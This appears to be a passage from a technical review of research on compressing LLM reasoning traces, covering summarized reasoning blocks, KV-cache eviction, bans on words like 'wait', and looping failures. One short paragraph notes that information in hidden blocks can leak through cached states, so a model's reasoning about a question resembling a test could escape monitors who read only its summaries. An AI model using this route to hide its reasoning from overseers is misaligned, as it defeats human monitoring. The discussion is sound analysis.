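It is hard to tell which tokens in an ordinary trace are the conclusions. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, avoided this problem by choosing two tasks with a fixed procedure. The tasks were long multiplication and finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on worked examples of each.

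For the grid, the trace lists the best total $T_{i,j}$ for reaching each cell, where $W_{i,j}$ is the number in the cell:

$$T_{i,j} = W_{i,j} + \max(T_{i-1,j},\ T_{i,j-1}).$$

If a cell contains 61 and the totals above and to the left are 20 and 56, its own total is 61 + 56 = 117. This trace contains only results, and the model stays accurate with it on grids too large to solve directly.

Multiplication traces also contain words, in lines such as "7*2=14, digit 4, carry 1". When Zhu and colleagues shortened these lines to "7*2 4 1", accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the deleted words were the same in every line and so carried no information, and the shortened lines kept the factors and multiplication signs.

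Next they replaced each digit and its carry with one "latent token", a position where the model reads and writes a list of 20 zeros and ones instead of a word. Ten entries encode the digit and ten encode the carry. Multiplication accuracy hardly changed, but on 4-by-5 grids, where each latent token has to hold a larger number, accuracy fell by 9%.

Merging neighboring cells of a 5-by-5 grid, so that nine latent tokens replaced 25, meant the model had to compare and add as many as three times between one token and the next. It still got most one- and two-digit totals right, but almost none of the larger ones. A model can apparently skip the steps between two conclusions only if it can get from one to the next in a single pass through its layers.

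The last experiment tests whether the model uses the written results. Zhu and colleagues changed one number in a trace, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They counted a success if the model gave the answer that the procedure produces with the wrong number. For example, changing a carry from 2 to 4 made the model write 8493 × 7 = 59471 instead of 59451. On products of two four-digit numbers, this worked in 7,383 of 9,999 cases, or 74%, and the success rate on grids was clearly higher. When the changed number was a carry, the model usually used it even though the digit product that contradicted it still appeared just before it.

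| Error after changing a number in a multiplication | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Shortcut: the model skips the procedure, usually when a factor is 0 or 1 | 1,291 |
| Addition: it adds the partial products wrongly | 767 |
| Reconstruction: a partial product doesn't match its own digits | 496 |
| Copying: a partial product doesn't appear correctly in the sum | 6 |
| Other | 56 |

In one shortcut error, the changed carry altered the next digit, but the model still wrote the correct value of 7967 × 1000, apparently by copying 7967 from the problem. The model didn't need the carry there because the answer was available elsewhere. The addition errors are less informative because a model can add incorrectly whether or not it uses the changed number.

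These results come from one small model trained on exactly these procedures. On real problems, a model also has to determine what counts as a conclusion.

### Summaries in place of blocks

Kontonis and colleagues, a team at Microsoft Research, trained models to do this in *MEMENTO*. Generation goes in a cycle:

1. The model writes a block of reasoning. It can read the prompt, all its earlier summaries and the block so far.
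2. It writes a summary of the block while the block is still in view.
3. The software removes the block's entries from the KV cache and keeps the summary's.
4. The model starts the next block.

The training data came from 228,000 traces by QwQ-32B. A GPT-5 model rated each gap between sentences as a possible stopping point, and an algorithm used the ratings to choose where to cut the traces. GPT-5 then wrote the summaries, graded them and revised the weak ones. Revision raised the share of summaries that passed from 28% to 92%.

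The failures show that a conclusion needs to contain enough detail for the model to continue from it. One first draft, for a problem about a playoff series, summarized the block as "proposes DP approach" (dynamic programming). The revised version defined the function f(n, a, b), its starting value and the rule for computing each value from the previous ones. A model that no longer has access to the block can continue from the revised version, but with the first draft it would have to set up the problem again.

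The average block has about 1,150 tokens and the average summary has 194, about 17% as many. Over a whole trace, summarizing reduces about 10,900 tokens of reasoning to 1,850.

Qwen3-32B scored 75.2% on AIME 2026 before this training and 72.6% after it, with the blocks hidden. Kontonis and colleagues report an average loss of 3.5 points for the 32B model and 6.3 points for the 8B model over five groups of tests in mathematics, science and code. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on the original traces, without summaries. This also lowered accuracy, so some of the loss came from fine-tuning rather than from hiding blocks.

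| Accuracy (%) | Original model | Fine-tuned on full traces | Summaries, blocks hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2026 | 66.8 | 64.7 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, average | 69.2 | 66.3 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2026 | 75.2 | 74.1 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, average | 74.7 | 72.9 | 71.2 |

Compared with the control, the 32B model lost an average of 1.7 points and the 8B model lost an average of 3.3, about half of the reported losses. The 8B model lost no points on MATH-500.

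Hiding the blocks seems to make the models less reliable rather than unable to solve particular problems. Kontonis and colleagues gave three models 64 attempts at each AIME problem from 2024 to 2026. The share of problems solved at least once was only 2.6 points lower for the models using summaries than for the original models. Reinforcement learning then raised the 8B model's AIME 2026 score from 57.3% to 64.9%, level with the control, although the control had no reinforcement learning.

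### What the summaries' cached states add

A *MEMENTO* model continues from both the words of its conclusions and the cached states it computed while each block was still visible. Recomputing those states without the blocks lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 66.1% to 50.8%.

The first score averages 64 attempts per problem and the second only eight. But another model that Kontonis and colleagues tested with eight attempts had a standard error of 3.2 points on AIME 2026, so a 15-point drop is too large to be due to chance. The text alone still preserved about three quarters of the accuracy.

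The passcode experiment looked at what the states contain. No code appeared in both the training and the test data, so the classifier couldn't succeed by memorizing codes. The share of digits it got right depends on the layer:

| States the classifier reads | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary of the block with the code, 4th layer | 51.6 | 53.8 |
| Same summary, last layer | 64.9 | 68.7 |
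| Next summary, 4th layer | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| Next summary, last layer | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| Guessing | 10.0 | 10.0 |

States from the summary before the block gave 10%, as expected, because the code didn't exist yet. The next summary never had access to the block, so its information must have come through states that had access to it. This route takes at least two steps of attention in successive layers, which fits the near-chance result at the 4th layer.

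A tiny four-layer model trained on sequences of digits and sums behaved similarly. A classifier recovered 26% of the digits from the next summary, 21% from the one after that, and about 13% seven blocks later. This leakage hardly changed during training, while the model's accuracy on its task rose from 77% to 95%. Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the leakage comes from the architecture rather than from training.

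The leak matters for monitoring. Suppose a model writes in a block that the question resembles a test and leaves this out of its summary. Someone who reads only the summaries would miss it, but the later reasoning could still depend on it through the cached states.

The passcode results also suggest that the leak passes on exact numbers poorly. If errors in the five digits were independent, a classifier that got 65% of the digits right would get the whole code right about 12% of the time, and one that got 26.7% right would almost never do so. A better classifier might recover more, and the model may preserve useful results more accurately than a random code. But the model doesn't necessarily use everything a classifier can read from a state. The recomputation test shows that the model uses something in these states but doesn't identify what it uses.

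### Carry-over without special training

In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) looked for the same effect in five models that had not been trained to summarize. Each model read a text containing a secret code, with a cache that held only the latest 512 tokens. It then had to pick the code from four candidates, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

When the code had just become unavailable, accuracy ranged from 32% for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to 97% for Mistral 7B and 100% for Muse Glimmer 30B. But at that point only the last token of the input lacked access to the code. The model had processed nearly all of the question with the code still in the cache, so it could already have retrieved the answer.

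A second version of the task was a better test because it placed the code nine tokens further back than the cache could reach at the final step. The last nine tokens, which make up most of the question, therefore had no access to the code. Mistral still scored 89% and Glimmer 96%, but Llama 3.1 8B fell to 56% and both Qwen models were near chance. Mistral and Glimmer were designed with layers that read only a window of recent tokens, and DeLise and Cromelin suggest that training with such layers may teach a model to pass information along. With only two such models, that remains a guess. Carry-over clearly doesn't require training in summarizing, but its strength varies a lot between models.

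The reverse is to keep cached states without any readable text. *AbridgeKV* trains a model to compress each finished block into the states of special pause tokens. When the researchers planted a value in a block and asked for it one to eight blocks later, the model recalled it in 73% of 372 cases, compared with 98% with the full cache. Recall didn't fall with distance.

Removing that block's states reduced recall to zero. With training, a block's own states can hold an exact number for a long time, but in this system the model couldn't retrieve the number even once from whatever had leaked into the states of other blocks.

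The same pattern appears in the model's unedited solutions. When the next block reuses a number from the compressed one, the model gives the number's later digits a probability of 0.99. Without the right states, that probability falls to about 0.69.

### Separating attempts from outcomes

Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, divide a trace into "try" blocks, which contain the working, and "outcome" blocks, which state the result. They cut a million mathematical traces at words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" and had a 70B Llama model summarize each piece in a sentence or two. The average try block has 688.5 tokens and the average outcome block 103.2, so keeping only the outcomes leaves 15% as many tokens as the tries contained.

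Fine-tuning Llama-Nemotron-8B on the new format, with nothing removed, raised its average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 71.0% to 73.6%. A control model trained with meaningless mask tokens in place of every outcome averaged 72.2%, so part of the gain doesn't depend on the content of the outcomes.

The team then trained the model further with finished attempts hidden, and also deleted them during generation. Average accuracy fell to 67.2%. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 46.7%, or from 19 of 30 problems to 14. These look like single runs, so the AIME figure is imprecise, but accuracy fell on all seven benchmarks.

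As in *MEMENTO*, the cached states of each outcome remain after the attempt is removed, and Sarwar and colleagues point out that these states were computed while the model could still attend to the attempt. Keeping them doesn't guarantee good results, however. On MATH-500, hiding the attempts lowered this model's score by 3.6 points, while the 8B *MEMENTO* model did as well as its control.

The quality of the conclusions may explain the difference. Sarwar and colleagues cut traces at fixed words, which can split a step in the middle, and had no grader to send back a summary that missed the main result. They name both the cuts and the summaries as likely causes. The two studies also used different models and training data, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

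### Passing on text alone

Other methods start each stretch of reasoning with an empty cache. The model receives the question and some earlier text, and computes new states for all of it. A deleted stretch can then influence later steps only through text that a person can read, though the person may not see its significance.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to continue from summaries in *InftyThink+*. In each round the model sees only the question and its latest summary, so that summary has to cover everything so far. They first fine-tuned models on traces divided into segments of up to 6,000 tokens, with summaries of up to 1,000 tokens, and then applied reinforcement learning to the whole sequence of rounds.

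| Accuracy on AIME 2024 (%) | One continuous trace | Rounds linked by summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distilled R1 1.5B, fine-tuned | 26.7 | 29.5 |
| Distilled R1 1.5B, after reinforcement learning | 38.8 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, fine-tuned | 44.1 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, after reinforcement learning | 50.3 | 52.3 |

These models lose little or nothing by working from text alone, and the smaller one gains a lot. But after reinforcement learning, the smaller model writes 28% more tokens when it reasons in rounds than when it reasons in a continuous trace. Some of the gain probably comes from the extra reasoning, and some of the extra tokens may go into redoing lost work.

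*The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) describes Delethink, a method that restarts the model from parts of its own trace instead of a summary. The model first writes up to 8,000 tokens. The software then clears the cache and restarts the model with the question, the first 100 tokens of the trace (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens, word for word. The model writes up to 4,000 more tokens, and the cycle repeats.

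A distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning under these conditions, matched or beat one trained with full access to traces of the same total length, about 24,000 tokens. It also kept improving when the researchers let it write up to 128,000 tokens, while the other model stopped improving near its training limit.

However, Delethink passes on the most recent reasoning, with all its working and repetition, rather than a set of conclusions. Like the recency window of Muennighoff and colleagues, it is evidence that the older text is not needed, but Delethink works without the help of cached states.

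| Study | What later steps can read | Do states that had read the deleted text survive? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kontonis and colleagues | Prompt, all summaries, current block | Yes |
| Sarwar and colleagues | Prompt, all outcomes, current attempt | Yes |
| *AbridgeKV* | Pause-token states with no readable text | Yes |
| Yan and colleagues | Prompt, latest summary, current round | No |
| Aghajohari and colleagues | Prompt, first 100 tokens, last 4,000 tokens, current chunk | No |

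### How much of this is training?

The text-only results make it more likely that part of the 15-point drop in *MEMENTO* comes from the mismatch with training. Yan and colleagues' models never had states from the deleted text and still perform well, so a model can apparently learn to put what it needs into words. Training a second copy of the *MEMENTO* model with recomputed states would show how much of the drop comes from the mismatch, but Kontonis and colleagues didn't do this.

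Training also affects how good the conclusions are. Yan and colleagues replaced the 1.5B model's summaries with ones by a separate 4B model. Before reinforcement learning, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.5% to 32.4%. After reinforcement learning, the same change lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.4%, with smaller losses on two other contests. Fine-tuning had taught the model the format, and reinforcement learning seems to have taught it to write summaries that it could use. The model also learned when to stop and summarize. Forcing a summary after every 5,000 tokens lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 1 point before reinforcement learning and 2.5 points after it.

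A model also needs training to continue well from a summary, even a good one. When Yan and colleagues gave the trained model's summaries to the ordinary distilled model, which started from the same weights, it continued less successfully than the trained model did.

Even with training, smaller models can lose a lot of accuracy when their earlier reasoning is hidden. Kontonis and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B to reason and then to write blocks of reasoning and summaries. It scored 44.7% on AIME 2024 with all its earlier text visible, and 32.7% after the final stage of training, with the blocks hidden.

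Delethink is the main evidence that some of this ability exists without training. Aghajohari and colleagues applied the same cycle of clearing and restarting to models not trained on it. The distilled 1.5B model did as well as it did with its full trace. With larger chunks of 16,000 tokens, two much bigger models matched or came close to their usual accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-120b solved 161 questions under Delethink and 159 with the full trace, and Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 138 either way.

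With 8,000-token chunks, the distilled R1 models had nearly the same accuracy whether they carried over 1,000 tokens of text or 7,000. Nothing led these models to prepare for a restart, so the last thousand tokens of an ordinary trace must usually contain enough to continue from or to work out the rest again. Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, needed more carried-over text on AIME and on code. With chunks of only 2,000 tokens, the distilled models rarely finished.

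Aghajohari and colleagues also looked for a task that would make the method fail. They chose crosswords because a solver has to remember every word it has filled in. On 7-by-7 puzzles, the untrained models did about as well as with the full trace. On 14-by-14 puzzles they did worse, because the filled-in grid and the list of words can be too long to fit in the carried-over text.

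## Are "wait", "so" and other filler words dispensable?

A summary leaves out most of the small words in an ordinary reasoning trace. Some are grammatical words and connectives, such as "the", "is" and "so". Others are turn words, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which mark a change of approach. Traces also contain a lot of punctuation and line breaks. Researchers disagree mainly about the turn words.

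### Grammatical words and punctuation

Xia and colleagues' 14B model learned to leave out many grammatical words with almost no loss of accuracy. But in Singh and Hakkani-Tür's experiments, grammatical words and punctuation were removed at about the average rate, while pronouns were removed early, so grammatical words aren't the most expendable part of a trace.

On AIME 2025, models rarely answered correctly when they had only the saved states at line breaks or only those at sentence endings. Wang and colleagues evicted cache entries at random, without protecting connectives or punctuation in the trace, and accuracy stayed fairly close to that of the full cache. A model may need some of these tokens, but it seldom seems to need any particular one.

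### Information about the answer at "wait"

The main argument that turn words matter rests on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of $Y$, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the entropy that remains once $X$ is known. If an answer is equally likely to be any of four numbers, its entropy is 2 bits. A clue that rules out two of them leaves 1 bit, so the clue and the answer share 1 bit of mutual information.

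Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, estimated this quantity for five distilled R1 models and QwQ-32B on 100 MATH problems. At each step of a trace, they compared the model's internal state with its state for the correct answer. These states are long vectors, which makes mutual information hard to compute, so they used a substitute that is high when problems with similar states also have similar answers.

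The estimate was low at most steps but sometimes jumped. Qian and colleagues call a step a peak if its value exceeds

$$Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1),$$

where a quarter of the values lie below $Q_1$ and a quarter lie above $Q_3$. Between 0.5% and 4.8% of steps were peaks, depending on the model. For comparison, this rule would mark about 0.35% of values drawn from a normal distribution, so the peaks are clear in some models and barely stand out in others. The words at the peaks were often "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Let", but also "The", "and" and "To".

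Qian and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability $p_e$ of a wrong answer:

$$p_e \le \frac{1}{2}\Big[H(y) - \sum_j I(y; h_j \mid h_{<j})\Big],$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and $h_j$ is the state at step $j$. Each term in the sum counts only information that the earlier states $h_{<j}$ don't contain. The measured peaks don't subtract that earlier information, so a peak could repeat what the model already had and leave the bound unchanged.

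The peaks also provide little evidence about rereading. By the paper's definition, the state at a peak is the one from which the model chooses "Wait", so the model computes it before the word is in the text. It also comes from the last layer, whose output is used only to choose the next token, so later tokens can't attend to it.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied the internal states that precede "wait". They found a small set of features that raise or lower the word's probability. Intervening on many of these features produced different kinds of reasoning, such as starting over, recalling facts or double-checking. The model may therefore begin to change course before it writes the word.

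### Forbidding the words

Qian and colleagues tested whether the peak words matter by setting those words' probabilities to zero during generation. Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks fell significantly, while forbidding the same number of randomly chosen other tokens had little effect. The paper shows the accuracies only in a plot and doesn't list the forbidden words.

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It is by a different team from *Random Attention*. Its method, NoWait, bans 17 words that QwQ-32B used often in its AIME 2025 traces. Five express hesitation or doubt ("wait", "hmm", "oh", "ah" and "maybe"), six introduce an objection or another option ("but", "however", "other", "another", "alternative" and "alternatively"), and four relate to checking ("verify", "check", "double-check" and "again"). The other two are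 "any" and "now". The table shows accuracy without and with the ban. AMC 2023 is an easier mathematics contest than AIME.

| Model | AMC 2023 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Change in tokens, AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | −31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | −23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | −14% |
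| Qwen3-14B | 96.3 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 73.3 | 78.0 → 61.3 | −18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5 → 94.5 | 77.3 → 72.7 | 74.6 → 60.0 | −15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.8 → 95.5 | 70.0 → 65.3 | 70.0 → 56.7 | −32% |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 71.5 → 72.0 | 39.3 → 30.7 | 44.7 → 33.3 | −38% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.0 → 72.0 | 34.7 → 26.7 | 40.0 → 31.3 | −40% |

The claim that models don't need these words is based on the first three rows. Wang and colleagues say those models were trained with reinforcement learning and the others were distilled, meaning trained on another model's traces. The distilled models lost little on AMC 2023 but 9 to 17 points on AIME 2025. Each AIME score comes from five runs on 30 problems and has a standard error of up to about 4 points. The small changes in the first three rows could therefore be chance, but the consistent losses in the other five are unlikely to be.

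The ban also did some damage outside mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B fell from 69.2% to 63.1% and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 49.1% to 40.9%.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, prevented R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from generating "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "alternatively", "maybe", "however", "but" and "okay". They report that its average score on six sets of mathematics problems changed from 43.9 to 44.0 and its responses became 30.6% shorter. But the six scores in their table average 41.5 without the ban and 40.9 with it, which is still a small loss, and the response lengths in the table give a reduction of 32%. Accuracy fell by about 1.6 points on the two AIME sets.

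Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, used a broader list of 31 words. It includes "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and "maybe", but also "I", "we", "let", "consider" and "using". They tested the 1.5B and 7B distilled Qwen models on GSM8K, AIME 2024 and two general tests, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro. The table shows accuracy on the first attempt.

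| Words forbidden | 7B: BIG-Bench Hard (%) | 7B: MMLU-Pro (%) | 7B: AIME 2024 (%) | 7B: GSM8K (%) | 1.5B: AIME 2024 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.7 | 38.7 | 21.6 | 91.2 | 15.1 |
| The 31 listed words | 66.0 | 41.5 | 23.4 | 89.5 | 10.1 |
| Randomly chosen words | 61.5 | 39.0 | 20.1 | 88.8 | 7.3 |
| Words of similar frequency | 64.9 | 39.4 | 20.5 | 88.4 | 10.0 |

Forbidding the listed words did less harm than forbidding either set of control words, for both models on all four tests. Qian and colleagues found the reverse.

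### Why the results disagree

The difference between the two sets of controls may explain that reversal. A model's vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens, most of which rarely appear in solutions to mathematics problems. If Qian and colleagues drew their control tokens from the whole vocabulary, forbidding them would change almost nothing. Yu and colleagues' "random" words include "value", "total", "first" and "given", which models use often in mathematics, and their frequency-matched words include "that", "which" and "this". Turn words could easily matter more than rare tokens but less than these common words.

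The lists of turn words also differ. Qian and colleagues' peaks include "The", "and" and punctuation. In another experiment, they removed punctuation and single characters from their peak words, leaving "So", "Let", "Hmm", "I", "Okay", "First", "Wait", "But", "Now", "Then", "Since", "Therefore", "If", "Maybe" and "To". If their ban used a similar list, it removed many of the words ordinarily used in argument, as well as "wait".

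Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, provide some evidence that banning ordinary words can lower accuracy. For each of three 32B models, they took the words likely to open a paragraph and picked the five most associated with wrong answers and the five most associated with correct ones. They then banned each group and averaged accuracy over AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500.

| Model | No ban (%) | Without words linked to wrong answers (%) | Without words linked to correct answers (%) |
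| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.0 | 77.3 ("wait", "alternatively", "but", "in", "if") | 80.2 ("I", "therefore", "the", "let", "first") |
| QwQ-32B | 74.7 | 70.1 ("this", "if", "in", "the", "alternatively") | 73.2 ("I", "therefore", "so", "first", "now") |
| s1.1-32B | 70.2 | 71.2 ("alternatively", "wait", "given", "if", "in") | 74.9 ("therefore", "so", "first", "now", "thus") |

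QwQ-32B lost 4.6 points under a ban that didn't include "wait", but its mathematics scores barely fell when NoWait banned 17 words, including "wait". "In", "if", "this" and "the" may be harder to replace than "wait". But if the three tests count equally, a single AIME problem moves these averages by 1.1 points, so the differences are imprecise. Forbidding both groups of words hurt the distilled R1 model less than forbidding only the first, which suggests some of these differences are noise.

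How a model was trained probably matters too. Qian and colleagues studied mostly distilled models, the kind that lost accuracy under NoWait. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models learned to organize their reasoning around the banned words and can't check their work properly without them. However, the distilled models in their comparison are also smaller, with at most 14 billion parameters, while two of the other three models have 32 billion. Before the ban, the three smaller Qwen3 models also surprisingly scored higher than Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, which may exaggerate their losses.

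Ding and colleagues also used small distilled models, as did Yu and colleagues, yet both groups found less damage. One likely reason is their lower limits on output length. Ding and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens and Yu and colleagues allowed 4,096, while NoWait's tests allowed 32,768. Under a low limit, forbidding "wait" makes the model skip some checks but also helps it finish before it runs out of tokens.

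Two of the studies tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024. Its accuracy rose by 1.8 points under Yu and colleagues' ban but fell by 8 points under NoWait. In the NoWait experiments, its unrestricted traces averaged 7,755 tokens, nearly twice the limit Yu and colleagues set. That limit can't fully explain the results, since the 1.5B model lost 5 points in Yu and colleagues' test despite it. Their longer list of banned words may have been too restrictive for the smaller model.

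Forbidding a word also doesn't stop a model from changing course. Qian and colleagues noticed that a model unable to write "Wait" might write "But wait" instead, and that accuracy sometimes rose as they forbade more words. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the model writes "There must be a mistake in my understanding", rereads the problem and corrects its answer from 170 to 350. Yu and colleagues had another language model classify the responses. On GSM8K, almost all of the 7B model's responses that had included some checking still included it under the ban.

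In one of NoWait's example traces, QvQ-72B-Preview was answering in English about a video of a pendulum but wrote the Chinese words for "any" and "another" and the Spanish word "otros" ("other"). All three English words were on the list of banned words. In another example, an algebra problem, Qwen3-32B derived essentially the same result five times in its usual trace, while its trace under the ban kept only two short checks.

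Many of the lost checks were probably unnecessary. Hwang and colleagues cut off traces at successive points and measured the probability of the correct answer. That probability often jumped, and "wait" occurred both before and after the jump. Before the jump, the word tended to introduce a revision or a new idea, while afterwards it mostly introduced another check of an answer the model had already found. A ban removes both uses, so whether it hurts accuracy depends on how often the model still needs to find the answer when it would have written "wait". That is more likely on hard problems, where the distilled models tested in NoWait lost the most accuracy.

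### Do later steps reread "wait"?

These bans test the effect of writing a word, not of rereading it. To find out whether later steps use a "wait" that is already in the trace, researchers would have to remove the word after the model writes it.

*ThinKV* (Ramachandran, Neseem and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this, but the experiment removed whole segments, typically 100–300 tokens long. The segments came from traces by gpt-oss-20b and were classed as reasoning, execution (calculations and code) or transitions (uncertainty and backtracking). The experiment compared the distribution of final answers with and without each segment, averaging over 50 continuations. Removing a transition usually changed the answers least, and removing reasoning changed them most. But a few transitions that contained backtracking were very important, and without them the model looped endlessly.

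Such a segment contains more than the word "wait". If it reads "Wait, the leading digit needs only three bits, so the total is 19", removing it also removes the correction. The model could then repeat the mistake, even if "wait" itself was useless.

Ramachandran and colleagues also blocked attention to one segment at a time, as Bogdan and colleagues had done with sentences. In their AIME example, all earlier segments became less influential after each transition. This suggests that the model relies less on earlier text after it changes course, but it doesn't show that the model rereads the word that signals the change.

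Ding and colleagues inserted a single "wait" into 100 responses that had none, and the probability of another "wait" rose about 100-fold over the next 20 positions. This could help explain why traces with one "wait" tend to have several, but a tiny probability can still be small after a 100-fold increase. The experiment also doesn't show that the word helps the model reach the right answer.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) deleted keywords such as "wait" and "but" from finished traces and used the traces as training data. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. Removing all the keywords lowered average accuracy from 66.3% to 63.0%. Removing half of them gave 65.9% and removing a fifth gave 62.3%, so the drop may be mostly noise. When they deleted all the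 reasoning steps and kept only the written solution, accuracy fell to 49.5%, below the 56.7% of the model before this training. A model can learn to reason from traces without these keywords, but the experiment doesn't test whether it rereads them in its own traces.

None of these studies directly tests whether a model still needs "Wait" after writing it. Such a test would let a model write "Wait, let me check 42 + 84", then evict only "Wait" from every attention head and compare the result with evicting an ordinary word. Even then, the cached states of "let me check" might already contain whatever "Wait" had contributed. The random-eviction results suggest that models rarely need at least the older uses of words like "Wait", since few would still have been in the cache.

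## What happens when something the model still needs has been removed?

Yu and colleagues, who designed the eviction rule AvoKV-E, warn that a model that has lost something it needs may redo finished work, get stuck in a loop or never reach an answer. In an accuracy score, a loop looks the same as any other mistake, and repeated work doesn't show up at all. Checking how traces end and how long they get can therefore help detect these losses.

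### Traces that never end

In *EPIKV*, Kolawole and Smith (2026) ran the distilled R1 models Llama-8B and Qwen-7B on 495 MATH-500 problems with 1,024 cache entries, a little under half the length of the median full-cache trace. They sorted failed traces into those that reached the limit of 8,192 tokens and those that stopped on their own with a wrong answer.

Their own rule, EpiKV, scores each token as the model writes it, based on how sharply the model's internal state changes there. Every 128 tokens, it also compares the queries of the eight newest tokens with the cached keys to see what the model is currently reading. The table includes a version without this comparison. For ThinKV, Ramachandran and colleagues' method, the table uses Kolawole and Smith's own implementation.

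| Rule | Llama-8B: ran to the limit | Llama-8B: wrong answer | Qwen-7B: ran to the limit | Qwen-7B: wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full cache | 89 | 60 | 55 | 49 |
| EpiKV | 91 | 56 | 73 | 50 |
| EpiKV without queries | 122 | 60 | 93 | 52 |
| RaaS | 87 | 62 | 99 | 50 |
| H2O | 97 | 68 | 124 | 48 |
| ThinKV | 158 | 143 | 191 | 153 |

Traces that ran to the limit account for all 68 errors that H2O adds on Qwen-7B compared with the full cache, and all 33 that EpiKV adds on Llama-8B without queries. Kolawole and Smith say that such traces account for most of the added errors under every rule, but the counts for Llama-8B don't quite support that. On that model, ThinKV adds 69 traces at the limit and 83 wrong answers, and H2O adds 8 of each.

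Except under ThinKV, finished traces are wrong about as often as they are with the full cache. But models probably loop more often on hard problems, so the finished traces may come from slightly easier ones, which could hide a small loss in accuracy. A model can also loop on a question it would otherwise have answered wrongly. On GPQA-Diamond, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, Llama-8B reached the limit on 76 questions with the full cache and 101 with EpiKV, while its wrong answers fell from 63 to 43.

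A trace that reaches the token limit might finish if given more tokens, so Kolawole and Smith doubled the limit from 8,192 to 16,384 for 100 of the MATH-500 problems. Under EpiKV, 10 of the 16 Llama-8B traces that had reached the old limit also reached the new one, and accuracy rose from 76% to 79%. Without queries, 18 of 23 reached the new limit. Most of these traces are therefore loops. Loops are common even with the full cache, perhaps partly because the models always chose the most probable next token, which tends to encourage repetition.

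In one problem, Llama-8B had to find the smallest multiple of 30 that contains only the digits 0 and 2. Under EpiKV without queries, it found the correct answer, 2220, wrote "which is 2220" 279 times, and then repeated the digit 2 until it reached the limit. With queries, it checked the answer and stopped after 3,505 tokens. A missing intermediate result can't explain this failure, because the model had already solved the problem.

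Eviction also changes which problems end in loops. On Llama-8B, RaaS and the full cache each fail on 149 problems, but each solves 42 that the other doesn't. In 63 of these 84 cases, the failed trace ran to the limit.

### Extra tokens can make loops more common

A larger budget generally improves accuracy. On Llama-8B, the version of EpiKV without queries rises from 57.8% with 512 entries to 71.3% with 4,096. But this version limits how many tokens it keeps from each part of the trace, so it can leave some of its budget unused. Kolawole and Smith tried filling the unused entries with the next-best tokens by the same score.

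On 100 problems with 1,024 entries, this increased the number of traces that ran to the limit from 23 to 38 on Llama-8B and from 16 to 24 on Qwen-7B. Accuracy fell from 66% to 62% on Llama-8B and from 78% to 73% on Qwen-7B. Results with 512 entries were mixed, and none of the four changes in accuracy is statistically significant. With 1,024 entries, using the current queries to choose all the tokens, including those that fill the empty places, gave an accuracy of 76% on Llama-8B and 79% on Qwen-7B.

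Kolawole and Smith argue that a score fixed when the model writes a token can't reflect whether the model still uses that token later. But rules that follow current attention carry a risk too. *LoopGuard* (2026), which studies long text generation in general, finds that once a model starts repeating itself, attention concentrates on the repeated text. A rule that keeps whatever gets attention then preserves the repetition and discards the rest, so current attention may be a good guide to what to keep only until a loop starts.

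Chang and colleagues attribute such loops to the loss of states with large value ranges. Kolawole and Smith reserved eight places for these states and found no improvement. Accuracy stayed at 66%, and 25 traces reached the limit instead of 23. This is a fairly weak test, because Chang and colleagues reserved at least 16 places and got larger gains when they reserved more.

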